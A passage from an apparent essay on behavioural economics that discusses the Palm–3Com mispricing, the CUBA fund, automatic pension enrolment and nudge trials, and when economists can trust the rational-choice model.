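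The Palm shares were hard to borrow. Thaler and Owen Lamont found that 3Com had sold only about 5 per cent of Palm to the public, so there were few shares to borrow, and lenders charged high fees for the few available. The trade was also risky for anyone who had to close it early. Palm had reached $165 earlier that day. If it had returned to that price, a trader who had sold 1.525 shares at $95 would have been about $107 worse off on that side of the trade, and her lender might have wanted the shares back. The negative valuation lasted for about two months.

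Most investors still had no easy way to beat the market, although at least one of the prices was plainly wrong. The rational model can explain why some professionals stayed away, but not why people paid $95 a share for Palm.

Thaler gives a more recent example, an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA. It held mostly American shares and some foreign ones, mainly Mexican, and owned nothing in Cuba. It usually traded at 10 to 15 per cent less than its investments were worth. When President Obama announced in December 2014 that he would relax relations with Cuba, the fund's price jumped to 70 per cent above the value of its investments, though that value had barely changed. The premium took about a year to disappear.

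Such cases show that markets can get prices badly wrong, but not how often they do. The economist Fischer Black suggested calling a market efficient if prices are between half and twice the true value, and guessed that this holds at least 90 per cent of the time. Thaler finds this about right, though he thinks the technology boom might have persuaded Black to use a factor of three. Such a market is efficient enough for an investor choosing a pension fund, but a twofold error is enormous for a government that relies on share prices to direct money to the best companies.

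Researchers in finance have increasingly turned from finding errors to explaining them. In *Behavioral Finance at 40*, the slides for a January 2025 lecture, the Yale economist Barberis (2025) describes a recent "cognitive turn" towards the mental processes behind investors' beliefs and preferences. Barberis published a paper with the same title as the slides in October 2026.

### Pensions and reminder letters

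Most households can't hire a trader to correct their mistakes. Automatic pension enrolment is a good test of how much this matters. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined an American company that had started to enrol new employees automatically. The share who joined the pension plan in their first year rose from about 49 per cent before the change to about 86 per cent after it. This is hard to explain with a model in which workers calculate how much it is best to save and then save that amount.

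More recent estimates of the long-run effect on saving are much smaller. Choi, Laibson, Cammarota and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American pension plans and allowed for what workers do later. Workers change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and many then withdraw their savings. Some who don't join at first join later anyway. The researchers estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, and automatic increases in contributions add another 0.3 per cent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year, plus another $150.

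British workers also offset some of the extra saving by borrowing. John Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment at small firms raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 a month for the average worker, and raised unsecured debt by about £7 a month.

A model that predicts no effect is therefore wrong by 37 percentage points about the share of workers who join, but by less than one per cent of income about how much people eventually save. A finance minister who used the jump in enrolment to measure new saving would greatly overestimate it. Still, many of these workers undid the default only when they changed jobs, whereas people following a plan would have undone an unwanted default at once, so the small effect on saving doesn't mean that workers had a plan all along.

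Published research has exaggerated the effects of other nudges too. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials that two American nudge units ran on about 23 million people. In the journals, the average nudge increased the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, which include those that failed, the average increase was 1.4 points, which means about 8 per cent more people did so than without the nudge.

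DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Suppose a new letter really increases sign-ups by 1.5 percentage points, but each trial is so small that its standard error is 4 points. A result will be statistically significant only if the measured increase is about 8 points or more. If journals publish only significant increases, every published trial will make the letter look at least five times as effective as it is.

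An average effect of 1.4 points is still a failure of the standard model, though a small one, when the letter contains no new information. An economist who ignored the wording of letters would usually lose little accuracy, but even a small improvement may be worthwhile for a government that sends millions of them. The nudge units mostly tested messages, so their results are weak evidence about defaults, which can have much larger effects on what people sign up for.

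### When to trust the approximation

Practice makes the rational model more accurate if people can see what their mistakes cost them. A driver who fills up every week sees the price of petrol displayed in large figures and soon notices a cheaper station. Gym members also get regular practice, but they aren't charged for each visit, so they don't see what it costs. Thaler cites a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier of members who paid about $70 a month for unlimited use. They went so rarely that each visit cost them more than $17, though they could have bought ten visits for $100. Members who quit had, on average, not been to the gym for 2.3 months before they cancelled.

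People can often choose well without practice if someone simplifies the choice for them. Participants did not need to rehearse the paired gambles once experimenters had added them up, and showing the total cost of a loan next to the monthly payment can help borrowers in the same way. But the seller has to want buyers to understand. A gym would lose money by explaining the ten-visit ticket, as would a lender by talking customers out of an expensive mortgage, so competition may reward firms for exploiting mistakes instead of correcting them.

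Arbitrage can correct a price even if most people are confused, but only when traders can cheaply bet against it. They couldn't do so with Palm, and they rarely can with houses. No one can borrow an overpriced house, sell it and return an identical one a year later. A correct price also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. A worker can put too little into a correctly priced fund for forty years.

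Economists can therefore use the rational model with some confidence to predict how a petrol tax will affect sales, or what will happen in a market where traders know what the goods are worth to them and deal with one another every day. They should be much more cautious about using it to predict how people choose a first mortgage or a pension. Nobody has tested the model on a random sample of economic decisions, so its overall success rate is unknown, and an economist who uses it in a new setting needs evidence from that setting or a very similar one.
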